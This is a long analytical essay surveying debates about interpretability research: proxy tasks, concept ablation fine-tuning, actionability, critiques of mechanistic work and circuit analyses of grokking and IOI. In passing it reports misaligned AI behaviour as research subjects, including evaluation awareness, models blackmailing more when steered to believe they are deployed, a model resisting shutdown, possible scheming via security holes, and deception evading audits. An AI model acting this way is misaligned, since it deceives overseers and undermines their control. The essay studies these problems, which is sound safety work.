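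One participant in the discussion with Ngo objected that curiosity drove much of the progress in AI, and that this progress is the source of the danger. Ngo answered that AI researchers in the early decades were trying to understand cognition, and that with deep learning the field paused that effort to optimise more legible metrics. He admitted that it's easy to make history fit such a story afterwards. His answer also conflicts with Gao's view that the same metric-driven progress in capabilities is a model for ambitious interpretability.

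## The case for research tied to proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once had much the same ambition as Gao. By the time Wiblin interviewed Nanda in July 2025, Nanda had moved from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" in the field to seeing a "high chance of medium big deal". In the December post, his whole team announced the same change and asked other researchers to follow.

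The Google DeepMind team dropped the goal of complete reverse-engineering but still looks inside models, and it would welcome even a very complicated method from ambitious research if the method verifiably worked on a task that matters. The team calls ambitious work one bet among several and doesn't want it to stop. It thinks the *marginal* researcher, the next person to choose a project, will probably do more good with a task to test their ideas against. When the team's post raises the question of whether this means giving up, the team first answers "Maybe?" and then says that, in a strictly technical sense, it does.

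### Reasons for the change

Models have become more interesting to study. Researchers had theorised about evaluation awareness for years, but before 2025 they had seen little of it beyond the occasional remark from a model that it seemed to be taking a test. Now they can study it in real models, along with other worrying behaviour. They have also got better at making *model organisms*, which are models they train to have a known flaw so that they can check a method's findings against it.

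The team was also disappointed with its own progress and everyone else's. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, are especially awkward for most interpretability tools, which take the text so far as given and study one *forward pass*, the computation that produces the next token. In a companion piece on research areas, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, Google DeepMind estimates that a model with 50 layers can do about 100 sequential steps of computation in one pass, and about 100,000 over a 1,000-token chain of thought. A full explanation of the last pass might show only that the model copied the answer from its chain of thought.

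The team also couldn't easily tell whether it was making progress. For much of 2024 it worked on SAEs and measured how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The reconstructions became more accurate, but nobody knew what the smaller error would allow anyone to do. The team thinks it learned far more once it tried SAEs on practical tasks, and it now wants people to judge ambitious work by such tasks too. Gao would disagree, since his metrics measure how much of a network an explanation accounts for. Everyone would want a perfect score on them, but it's less clear what anyone could do with an explanation that scores 0.4 that they couldn't do with one that scores 0.3. Ambitious research will probably produce scores in this range for a long time.

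The team suspects that networks have some legible structure containing the main drivers of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also matter for performance. If so, the early work on a network is the most rewarding, and getting closer to a complete understanding takes more and more effort. This is the team's interpretation of the field's record, and the team says its decision to change course didn't depend on it.

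The team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights and weak at being complete or precise, so it looks for uses that don't need high confidence. For example, if a model put a security hole into important monitoring code, people would want to know whether it was scheming or just confused, and for that they would need evidence about a single incident. The companion piece calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", which is nearly the opposite of Olah's hope of showing that a model will *never* do something. The team admits that it has picked the easier problem. It is harder to investigate a model that might be deceiving everyone but has done nothing suspicious, because there is no incident to start from.

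### The procedure, with concept ablation as an example

Nanda describes choosing a project as applying a series of filters. The team starts with everything that might help AGI go well, then narrows it in turn to work that is on the critical path, that interpretability researchers are better placed to do than others, and that they can test on today's models. In a *focused* project, the researchers start with a theory of change, use it to choose a North Star, and then choose a proxy task to guide the work.

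The post's example is a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised through MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Their theory of change was that developers could make models safer if they could more directly control what fine-tuning teaches. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. For example, a very capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. The North Star was therefore to control fine-tuning when such a cue has to stay in the data. As a proxy task, the researchers took data in which every example contained a cue and tried to stop a model from learning it without changing the data.

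According to the team, a proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince a researcher that they had got closer to the North Star. This task meets that standard fairly well. The cue is in every example, so nothing in the data favors the intended lesson, and any improvement has to come from the method.

Researchers should then try the easiest methods for a few days: prompting, steering, probes, reading the chain of thought, or a *prefill attack*, which forces the opening words of the model's answer. They should develop a new method only if these baselines fail, and should first find out why they failed. They must then compare the new method with the baselines on the same task. The team prefers quick methods because they give more insight for the time spent, and because every additional setting on a large model is another place for bugs. When the team investigated a model that resisted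 being shut down, it stopped after reading the chain of thought and rewording the prompt, because that had answered the question. What counts as simple depends on the lab, so researchers who already have software that traces circuits for them should treat it as a standard tool.

Casademunt and Juang went through several ideas that didn't work. One was to remove the unwanted concepts from the gradients, the signals that determine how training changes the weights. The method that worked, *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), removes them from the activations while the model is being fine-tuned. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted concepts, each activation vector h becomes

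h′ = h − VVᵀh

where VVᵀh is the part of h that lies in the unwanted subspace. Once that part is gone, a solution that relies on those directions no longer reduces the training loss, so training favours a different one. The researchers used CAFT to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways.

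The companion piece is cautious about all methods that use a model's internals to influence its training, because strong enough training pressure will break them (a model could presumably learn to represent the same concept along other directions) and companies would have to change their training software considerably to use them. The methods also compete with an "extremely strong baseline", getting better data. CAFT's proxy task rules out this baseline by forbidding changes to the data. Success on the task shows that the method can help when better data isn't available, but not how often developers are in that position.

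### Exploratory projects and the two-week limit

In an *exploratory* project, researchers follow their curiosity in deciding what to do next and turn to the proxy task at the end. The team limits where they start and how long they continue, so that they don't get drawn into interesting but unimportant problems.

Researchers should start in a setting that resembles future systems in important ways and is likely to offer useful tasks, such as reasoning models or the odd behaviour of deployed models. Toy models and very small language models such as GPT-2 Small don't qualify, because researchers could easily spend their time on quirks that larger models don't share. The team would support a project on such models only if it had an unusually convincing proxy task, and Gao's plan to begin with an interpretable GPT-1 would have to meet that standard.

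Researchers also decide beforehand how long to explore. The team aims for two weeks and recommends stopping every few days to ask what the big idea is. When the time is up, they look for a proxy task, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once, again for a fixed time. After that, they should try another approach or problem. The team allows more time when experiments are slow, such as in work on new architectures.

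The last step is validation. Researchers may devise the test after the insight, but they shouldn't phrase it only in the field's own terms. For example, they might find an SAE latent that affects the model's output and seems, from the texts that activate it, to represent evaluation awareness. The team considers this weaker evidence than finding that a vector made from evaluation-related prompts changes how often the model uses blackmail.

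Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) carried out a project of this kind in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, to find out what a language model learns when developers train it to reason. In the post's somewhat simplified history, they took text that a reasoning model had written and compared its predictions, token by token, with those of the base model, which hasn't had the reasoning training. The predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and goes back over an earlier step. When the base model had to continue from "Wait", it was decent at backtracking. The researchers guessed that the base model already had such skills but couldn't tell when to use them.

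They tested the guess by building a hybrid of the two models. First they collected 430,122 sentences of reasoning, averaged the activations within each sentence, and trained SAEs on the result. These SAEs had dictionaries of only 5 to 50 entries, so they sorted the sentences into a few kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, the researchers then searched for a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model had written. In the finished hybrid the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model reads along. An SAE picks the kind of step that should come next from the reasoning model's activations, and the matching vector steers the base model towards it. Nobody changes the base model's weights. The measure of success is the share of the gap in accuracy that the hybrid closes:

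(hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

The 2025 version of the study reported a share of up to 91% on two sets of maths problems, with steering on only 12% of tokens. A 2026 revision separates models trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model's own successful attempts, from distilled models, which learned by imitating another model's reasoning. The four RL-trained models recovered 76% on average over three sets of problems. On grade-school maths, for instance, the largest base model got 69.5% of answers right, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. The four distilled models averaged only about 8%, and some of their hybrids did worse than the base model alone.

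The controls in the revision are fairly convincing. On two of the RL-trained models, the complete hybrid recovered about 77%. This fell to between 20% and 28% when the researchers chose the kind of step at random, and below zero when they replaced the vectors with random ones of the same length. The recovery therefore depends both on the vectors' directions and on choosing correctly among them.

It's more worrying that all five pairs of models in the 2025 results for grade-school maths belong to groups that do badly in the revision. Four are distilled, and the fifth had both kinds of training. For the largest distilled model, the share of the gap closed fell from 82% to 32%. However, the two versions measured accuracy differently, and the gap in the earlier one was only 2.2 percentage points (92.6% for the base model and 94.8% for the reasoning model), so 82% of it was less than two points.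 The revision still supports the idea that reasoning training mostly teaches a model *when* to use its skills, but only for RL, and the evidence comes from models that weren't in the earlier results. Venhoff and colleagues add that the low figures for distilled models could be partly due to a failure to find the right vectors. An objective test did eventually correct the overly broad claim, but the first version had also passed its proxy task, and under the team's rules the researchers could have stopped there.

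### Lindsey's looser approach

For the post, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic compared his team's approach with this procedure. His team takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries everything it can think of until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful before that, and he is wary of focusing on them.

His team's work on evaluation awareness shows why. Curious about what would happen, the researchers steered a model towards thinking that it was in real use, and it blackmailed people more often. The increase showed them that the work was promising, but it would have been a terrible target. If they had searched for whichever vector produced the most blackmail, the rate of blackmail would no longer have been evidence about the model. Stopping the model from mentioning tests would also have been a poor target, because many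 vectors did that without affecting blackmail.

The researchers on the assistant persona project also found their objective task late. They already had their direction when they asked whether holding the model far along it would make the model harder to trick into breaking its rules, without making it less capable. Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have failed if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the beginning. They took a month or two to find anything, so a two-week limit with one extension could easily have ended the project.

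The team's explanation is that Lindsey's group has excellent taste, is among the first to look inside new models, and has private training data, so there is a lot for it to discover by chance. The team thinks most researchers have neither the taste nor the access and should keep the limit. This is plausible, but it also means that the best examples of free exploration don't count against the team's advice. The post's evidence is the team's own experience. A fair test would compare similar researchers working with and without a time limit.

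### What the argument assumes

One of the post's two premises is that the main priority is for AGI to go well. Researchers who would rather understand networks for their own sake have less need for a theory of change or a North Star. The team thinks they should still test their insights on objective tasks, because a satisfying explanation can be false whatever the goal of the research.

The other premise is that work should pay off within about ten years. The team thinks AGI could plausibly arrive in two to five years, and especially values work that would be useful by then. It would want short feedback loops even if AGI were 20 years away, because it believes long-term progress generally consists of shorter steps. A researcher who is confident that AGI is distant can therefore ignore the urgency and still accept the method. Ngo also rejects the belief about short steps, at least for the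 most important discoveries, so he has little reason to adopt the method.

The argument also assumes that the first truly dangerous systems will look fairly similar to today's language models, which the team expects if AGI comes soon. Otherwise, success on a current model would be poor evidence about the systems that matter. The team discusses this premise only when answering objections, where it says that anyone who expects something wildly different should be less enthusiastic about nearly all experimental safety work. That is true, but it doesn't help someone like Gao, who expects AGI to look very different, decide what to work on.

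### Objections

The team's lie detector example showed that researchers can optimise a proxy task until it stops measuring what they care about. The team suggests that researchers keep looking for ways the proxy and the North Star could diverge, and try their methods on different data. A commenter on the post pointed out that this would be difficult for prefill attacks, which are good at getting secrets out of current models, but perhaps only because these models don't recognise them. If so, a test on current models would favour a method that will fail on smarter ones. The commenter suggested training model organisms to recognise prefill attacks and comparing methods on those. The reply was that model organisms are fine for testing one specific expectation about future models, but that a real model is better whenever it shows the problem naturally. The commenter largely agreed. In either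 case, researchers have to guess how future models will differ from current ones, and they can't check that guess with a score on the proxy task.

Another worry is that quick results will crowd out breakthroughs. The team wants part of the field to do undirected work, but replies that persevering with a great idea is easier than knowing which ideas are great. It adds that researchers who see signs of progress after two weeks can decide to continue. One commenter compared the approach to looking for lost keys under the lamp post first, because if they are there you will find them sooner. This is sensible as long as someone eventually also works on problems that don't show early signs of progress.

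The team believes the field already has enough curiosity-driven work, but finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering in particular. The case for its advice to become more pragmatic also weakens as more researchers follow it.

The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the approach will stop producing understanding. It distinguishes between judging research by whether researchers learned something real about a model and judging it by whether they improved a chosen number, such as how often the model deceives people. A method can do well by one standard and badly by the other. The essay predicts that a field which tries to keep both standards will end up with only the second, because an improved number is easier to recognise as progress. Comparison with black-box baselines would then decide which research survives.

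The essay's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, which use a model trained to translate activations into readable text. Their developers warn that nobody can trace an explanation back to a particular part of the activation, and that the translating model could describe things that aren't there. The essay concludes that the method fails as a way to understand models and might fail as a way to monitor them. These flaws are serious, but they come from using one language model to interpret another, and the essay doesn't show that pressure to improve a metric caused them. A good way to catch invented explanations would be a proxy task in which researchers run the method on a model organism whose hidden aim is known.

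The post's rules are also less strict than the essay implies. Only projects that contribute a new method have to beat simpler methods. Projects that contribute understanding need only make a correct and non-trivial prediction, which is how the hybrid model qualifies. However, the team also says that most contributions relevant to safety are about methods, because few insights into today's models will be directly useful later. Most projects would therefore still be judged against simpler methods, which is the concern raised in the essay. The team would want researchers whose method loses that comparison to switch to the simpler one and continue working on their question. This works if the simpler method can answer the question, but it doesn't help research whose tools perform badly for years before they become useful, because the researchers would probably have dropped it at one of the early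 checks.

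## The case for judging interpretability by practical use

A pragmatic project can succeed at its proxy task without anyone outside the field using the result. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want to judge research by which decisions it changes outside the field, such as those made by hospital staff, regulators, or the team that trains the next model. The twelve authors, most of them at universities, think interpretability has plenty of methods but no agreed way of telling when research has succeeded.

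They want to reform the field. Other critics saw the same shortage of practical results and concluded that mechanistic interpretability should get far less money and talent.

### What makes research actionable

Under the paper's definition, research on a model is *actionable* if its findings guide actions that serve some purpose other than interpretability. An action here is a decision that people would not have made without the finding. If a company fixes a fault by retraining its model, and researchers then locate the feature behind the fault, their finding may be correct and interesting, but it isn't actionable because nobody acted on it.

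Orgad and colleagues measure actionability on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely researchers specify an action, from a vague remark that the work might help safety to full instructions. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action helps. The paper describes three of the four combinations of low and high concreteness and validation.

Its example of research that is low on both scales is a 2021 finding by Mor Geva, one of the twelve authors, and others, that an MLP layer works like a memory. Leaving out constants, one can write the layer's output as

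M(x) = Σ f(kᵢ·x) vᵢ

where the kᵢ come from the layer's first matrix, the vᵢ from its second, and f is the nonlinear function between them. Each "key" kᵢ responds to some pattern in the input x, and the layer then adds the matching "value" vᵢ to the residual stream. This didn't tell anyone to do anything. In the corner with high concreteness and low validation are approaches for verifying scientific models so that people can trust their predictions, which their inventors specified but didn't test. Model editing is high on both. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used the memory view to change single facts in a language model, by altering what a layer returns for a given key, and measured how well this worked. The paper has no example of a vague action with strong evidence, presumably because nobody can test an action that nobody has specified.

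The standard is awkward to apply because a reviewer in 2021 would have had to give the memory finding low marks, even though it later led to the editing method. Orgad and colleagues accept this. They call exploratory work imperative, don't dispute Bau's point that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful, and ask the field to track actionability without demanding it of every project. But according to their companion piece, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), most existing research is low on both scales. If the field needs such work, someone has to decide how much is too much, and Orgad and colleagues don't offer a way to do that.

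### Incentives and baselines

Orgad and colleagues blame the shortage of useful results largely on what the field rewards. Conferences accept papers for a new method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method has to do better on an established benchmark, and over the years researchers moved from toy problems to realistic ones. Interpretability researchers have faced no such pressure, and many still study how a small model predicts a single token, although users read whole answers. (The paper also cites a study in which most citations of interpretability work credited ideas rather than changes to models, and a workshop on actionability where reviewers flagged about a fifth of the submissions as not actionable enough.)

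The main proposed remedy is to compare interpretability methods with ordinary machine learning, instead of "grading on a curve" by comparing them only with one another. Under this proposal, someone who steers a model with an SAE to improve its refusals should also try a targeted prompt and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Only the SAE's advantage over these simpler methods counts. On the AxBench benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering.

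Google DeepMind's team makes much the same demand of new methods. Orgad and colleagues extend it to explanations that people read, comparing how the same people perform with and without the explanation. For doctors, researchers would have to measure whether the explanation leads to better or faster decisions, and earlier studies suggest that explanations don't reliably help. Even a perfectly accurate list of interacting layers can be useless to a radiologist, who wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features.

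The paper also makes an argument that should appeal to people who care only about knowledge. A finding that holds up when applied to a practical problem is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* likewise warns against relying on elegance, since many elegant mathematical structures have no use. This is a good argument for testing, but a method can work for reasons other than the ones its inventor proposed. Orgad and colleagues partly address this by also asking whether an intervention changes what the explanation says it should change, and nothing else. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a standard that fits the argument more closely. They want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, which a claim can be before anyone has found a use for it.

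### More kinds of use than pragmatic interpretability allows

Google DeepMind's team cares about one future outcome, that AGI goes well. Orgad and colleagues also count improvements in performance, medical decisions and public policy, including benefits today. One of their examples is a project that traced a robot's performance back to individual training demonstrations. By removing the harmful ones, the researchers matched or beat the best earlier results with 33% of the original data. The project clearly succeeds under the actionability standard, but a pragmatic researcher might reasonably ask what it has to do with AGI. Conversely, a pragmatic project may confirm a prediction about evaluation awareness without changing anyone's decisions this year.

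Amodei also sees uses beyond safety, such as explaining decisions when the law requires it and understanding patterns in DNA and protein data that models can predict but biologists can't yet explain. Orgad and colleagues would judge a method's value for policy by whether it makes audits or monitoring cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing a deployment. They admit that the central problem for policy, making credible claims that a model has no dangerous mechanism, is largely unsolved even for models with public weights.

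The wide definition sometimes makes successes too easy to find. To show the value of knowing when a model is uncertain, the paper cites a system that cut costs by up to 98% while matching GPT-4, by sending each question to a suitable model. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that this system used a separate scoring function and did not directly use any interpretability technique. In another example, radiologists used GPT-4 to extract clinical data, but the transparency came from a rule-based system attached to the model. Both tools may be excellent, but they provide little evidence about whether studying activations and weights is useful.

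### Casper and Segerie in 2023

Much of this criticism predates the label "actionable". In February 2023 Stephen Casper began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, which argued that interpretability research was far from producing anything an engineer could use. He wanted researchers to prove an explanation by using it to predict how a model handles new inputs, edit the model in a controlled way, or replace the model with a simpler program reverse-engineered from it.

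Casper complained that researchers in mechanistic work in particular picked their best examples, studied toy problems, relied on human labour that wouldn't scale, and didn't produce competitive tools. He thought the toy problems hid the real difficulty, which is coming up with the right hypothesis about a mechanism. A person can guess how a network solves a problem if they could have written the program themselves, but a problem like that doesn't need a network. He therefore thought the field should prioritise automating the search for hypotheses. He still considered work on internal mechanisms key to fixing faults that testing is unlikely to reveal.

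In May 2024 he tested the field's progress in an unusual way, by publishing ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. As he explained after the paper came out, in *EIS XIII* (2024), it had brilliant experiments but fell short of his expectations, and he began to suspect *safety washing*, research that makes a company look responsible without making its models safer. He later put a number on the shortfall. If he had given an achievement probability p, the paper gained 1 − p for managing it and lost p for failing. Added up, this is simply

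(achievements) − (sum of the probabilities)

and the paper scored −0.74, so it managed about three-quarters of one achievement fewer than he had expected. He also noted that all his predictions were on the right side of 50%, which means that the paper did everything he had thought more likely than not. This is a thin basis for suspicions about motives, although he was right that the practical demonstrations were still missing.

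Later in 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety, published a broader attack, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023). He went through twenty ways Nanda had suggested the field might reduce risk and rejected most of them. His general rule was that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". He said he had deliberately overstated his claims to start a discussion.

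Segerie's best argument is against *enumerative safety*, which covers plans like Olah's to check a model's features one by one. A feature that responds to guns, for example, may mean that the model is planning violence or just that it can recognise a gun. Danger comes from how features work together and what the model does in the world, so checking that every feature is harmless doesn't show that the model is. Olah could answer that he also wants to understand circuits. Segerie replied that this was the same plan with larger parts. That seems too quick, because a circuit could show whether the model is recognising a gun or deciding to use one, but someone would still have to show that no combination of circuits is dangerous.

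Segerie also thought audits for deception were out of reach. On Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, only the two highest levels would help against deceptive models, and Segerie estimated that the field had reached only the second. A model also might not be thinking about deception during an audit if it had no opportunity to gain from it. He expected developers to learn more by prompting models and reading their reasoning, since the first dangerous systems would probably have to write out their plans. His view anticipated that of Google DeepMind's team, which now recommends starting with the chain of thought.

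His last complaint was that interpretability drew people away from other useful work. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of 16 final projects were about interpretability. He still wanted some researchers to work on it, but he also wanted more people on governance, adversarial testing and preventing deception in the first place. The projects were chosen by beginners three years ago, so they can't show that interpretability has too many people now.

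### Hendrycks and Hiscott on complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field's goal is itself mistaken. Large models are complex systems, in which very many weak interactions produce behaviour that the individual parts don't show. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules, and people often can't explain why they chose one parking space over the next.

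Their most precise argument is about compression. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a text that short captured the model's behavior, someone could presumably build a far smaller model that does the same job. Much of a model's size goes into cases that no simple rule covers, so a short explanation has to leave them out, and danger often comes from unusual cases.

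This argument is convincing against anyone who hopes to describe a whole model in a paragraph. It is less convincing against Olah's comparison with a database, because understanding how a telephone directory works takes a minute and doesn't make the directory any shorter. It also doesn't rule out a good explanation of a single incident, which can ignore most of the model. But it does make Olah's "never" harder to establish, because a short account omits the exceptions he would need to check.

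Hendrycks and Hiscott then turn to the record, which they describe as returns that are "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade. They discuss five disappointments:

- *Feature visualisations*, pictures of what activates a neuron, often look too strange to match with any human concept.
- *Saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter to a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.
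- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished on another dataset.
- A study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model took months to find components involved in one task, and these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

The list is fair about these methods, but it is a selective picture of the field. It includes saliency maps, which don't try to reverse-engineer anything, and omits findings that have lasted, such as the induction circuit. The proposed alternative is also less of a departure than the title suggests. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour *representation engineering*, which looks for meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons, then strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks's own group uses this approach,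 and Google DeepMind's team works similarly with probes and steering vectors. So the article is an argument against starting from neurons and circuits, and a researcher could accept all of it and still study activations.

### Potts's replies

In August 2025, Christopher Potts of Stanford answered objections of this kind in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts 2025). He points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He argues that they should be easier to understand than living things, and that biologists haven't given up on those. The comparison supports useful understanding as a goal more than complete understanding, since biologists cure diseases without a full account of a cell.

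Potts gives examples to rebut the charge that interpretability hasn't improved anything. In 2013 two researchers found a state-of-the-art image classifier by using a new method for attributing a network's decisions. The discovery of induction heads led to better *state space models*, a family of alternatives to the transformer, and the discovery of register tokens improved transformers for vision. Potts also argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks behave, and he counts even improvised analysis as interpretability. Almost any innovation would count as a success for the field under such a broad definition, so his specific examples are better evidence than the general claim.

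Some critics cite Rich Sutton's *Bitter Lesson*, the observation that simple methods with more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Potts denies that interpretability has to produce methods that depend on such knowledge. For example, researchers studying how transformers represent a word's position found schemes that scale better, which helped make very long inputs possible.

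Potts finds the objection about safety the hardest to answer, and he concedes most of it. He had no example of interpretability succeeding in safety work. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the model's training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to analyse the model's circuits. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working. He also advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety". Orgad and colleagues can cite a newer case, since Anthropic analysed internal activations in its safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025.

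### When success makes models more capable

Both Potts and Orgad et al. cite induction heads as proof that interpretability leads to better architectures. Segerie cites the same example as proof that interpretability may do harm, because better architectures bring dangerous systems closer. By 2024 this worry was common enough that *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, listed capability gains among the risks.

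Segerie argues that developers can measure speed and accuracy easily but have no clear measure of safety, so they will find it easier to turn an insight into a faster model than into a safer one. Once researchers publish, they can't control which use comes first. He quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who in 2023 urged people to keep interpretability research closed if it could significantly advance capabilities.

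Together, Potts's two answers strengthen this worry. If interpretability had improved performance several times by August 2025 but had no demonstrated safety success, anyone who cared only about safety had reason to wonder whether the field was helping. However, a few better architectures don't show that it sped up AI development by much. Casper expects the tools to favour defenders, because removing a capability should be easier than adding one, but he has little confidence that companies will use them only for safety. By late 2024, his highest standard for the field was a net benefit to safety, above competitive usefulness, and he thought that nobody had met it.

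Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that some people see performance gains as a "dual use" problem, but say they prefer a broader framework centred on human users. This is a value judgement, and it will satisfy people who think more capable models are good for those users. A new architecture gets the same actionability score whether it makes the world safer or more dangerous, so a funder concerned with safety would need a second test.

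### Disagreements about facts

People who value different things will go on disagreeing about what interpretability is for. But they also make conflicting claims about five matters that evidence can help to settle:

- **How much of a network researchers can explain.** Gao expects stricter tests and simpler circuits to lead towards a full account, while Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the exceptions to defeat any account that people can follow.
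- **Whether the tools beat simpler methods.** Segerie predicted that they usually wouldn't, and both Google DeepMind's team and Orgad's group want researchers to check every time.
- **Whether partial understanding is already useful for safety.** Potts had no example in August 2025, whereas the pragmatic programme depends on finding some.
- **How often basic findings lead to applications.** Bau and Ngo think the most important uses are impossible to foresee. The path from the memory view of MLPs to model editing is one case in their favour, but a single case doesn't give a rate.
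- **How much time there is, and what future systems will look like.** A programme that needs ten years is a poor bet if dangerous systems arrive in three, and a tool made for today's language models may be useless if those systems work differently.

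## How far reverse-engineering of networks has got

Two studies from 2022 and 2023 set the standard for reverse-engineering a transformer. One explained a small network that only adds numbers. The other explained a single skill of GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI trained on web text. Ambitious researchers have since been trying to explain a language model as thoroughly as the network that adds.

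### A network that adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. The training data included only 30% of the possible pairs. At first the network memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*.

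The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, its embedding supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb. The attention and MLP layers then combine them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, the final matrices compute cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 when c is correct, because a + b − c is then either 0 or 113, and 113 steps make a whole number of turns. A single frequency would separate the right answer poorly from the wrong ones, since two wrong answers would still score about 0.998. The network that the researchers studied most closely uses five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It adds up the five cosines, which all peak together only at the correct answer, so that answer gets a clearly higher total.

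A formula with only these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Replacing the real logits with the formula's output reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5% apparently did not help the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The account also explained why test performance jumped late in training. The trigonometric mechanism had been growing gradually long before the jump, which came only when training removed the memorised answers that interfered with it.

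It's hard to ask for much more than this. But Casper complained about this kind of problem, in which the network has one task and the solution is a formula that a person can recognise.

### A circuit in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to find out how. They called the task *indirect object identification* (IOI). A simple solution is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and write the other.

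The researchers started at the output and worked backwards with a technique they called *path patching*. They replaced what one attention head sends along a chosen route with what it sends for a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell. This led them to a circuit of 26 heads. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first and signal that the name has already occurred. At the end of the sentence, *S-inhibition heads* pick up this signal and turn the attention of the *name mover heads* away from "John". The name movers then copy the name they still attend to. Two other heads reduce the model's preference for the right answer, perhaps to stop it from being too confident.

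If the model relies on spotting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should lead it to the wrong name. When the researchers added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers admit that somebody could have found this weakness without the circuit, but the explanation led to a risky prediction that came true.

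The circuit covers only attention heads, although the model can't do the task without its later MLP layers. Wang and colleagues also don't know what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend. They were most surprised that knocking out all three name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, made up for the loss. They added eight of these *backup name movers* to the circuit and guessed that these heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

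Self-repair of this kind is a serious obstacle to a complete account of a network. If researchers remove an important component and others compensate, the removed component looks unimportant, and the researchers end up studying a network that behaves differently from the intact one.

### What a score of 87% means

Researchers usually grade a circuit by the share of the model's performance that it recovers. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) gives the ratio as

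faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance on the task, M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated (replaced by uninformative values), and ∅ is the empty circuit, with all heads ablated.

For IOI the measure is the average difference between the logits of the two names. The full model scores 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary". The circuit falls short by 0.46, so it scores 3.10, or about 22 to 1. Wang and colleagues give no score for the empty circuit, but it should be zero. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another, so when every head is stuck at its average, the end of the sentence has no access to the names, and any preference between randomly chosen names averages out. The ratio is therefore

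(3.10 − 0) / (3.56 − 0) ≈ 0.87

A circuit can score well and still omit a lot, so the 87% doesn't mean that the researchers explained 87% of the behaviour. If a model has two mechanisms that can each do a task alone, a circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested for *completeness*, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, this should affect both equally. It did when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found small sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. They couldn't make much sense of those sets.

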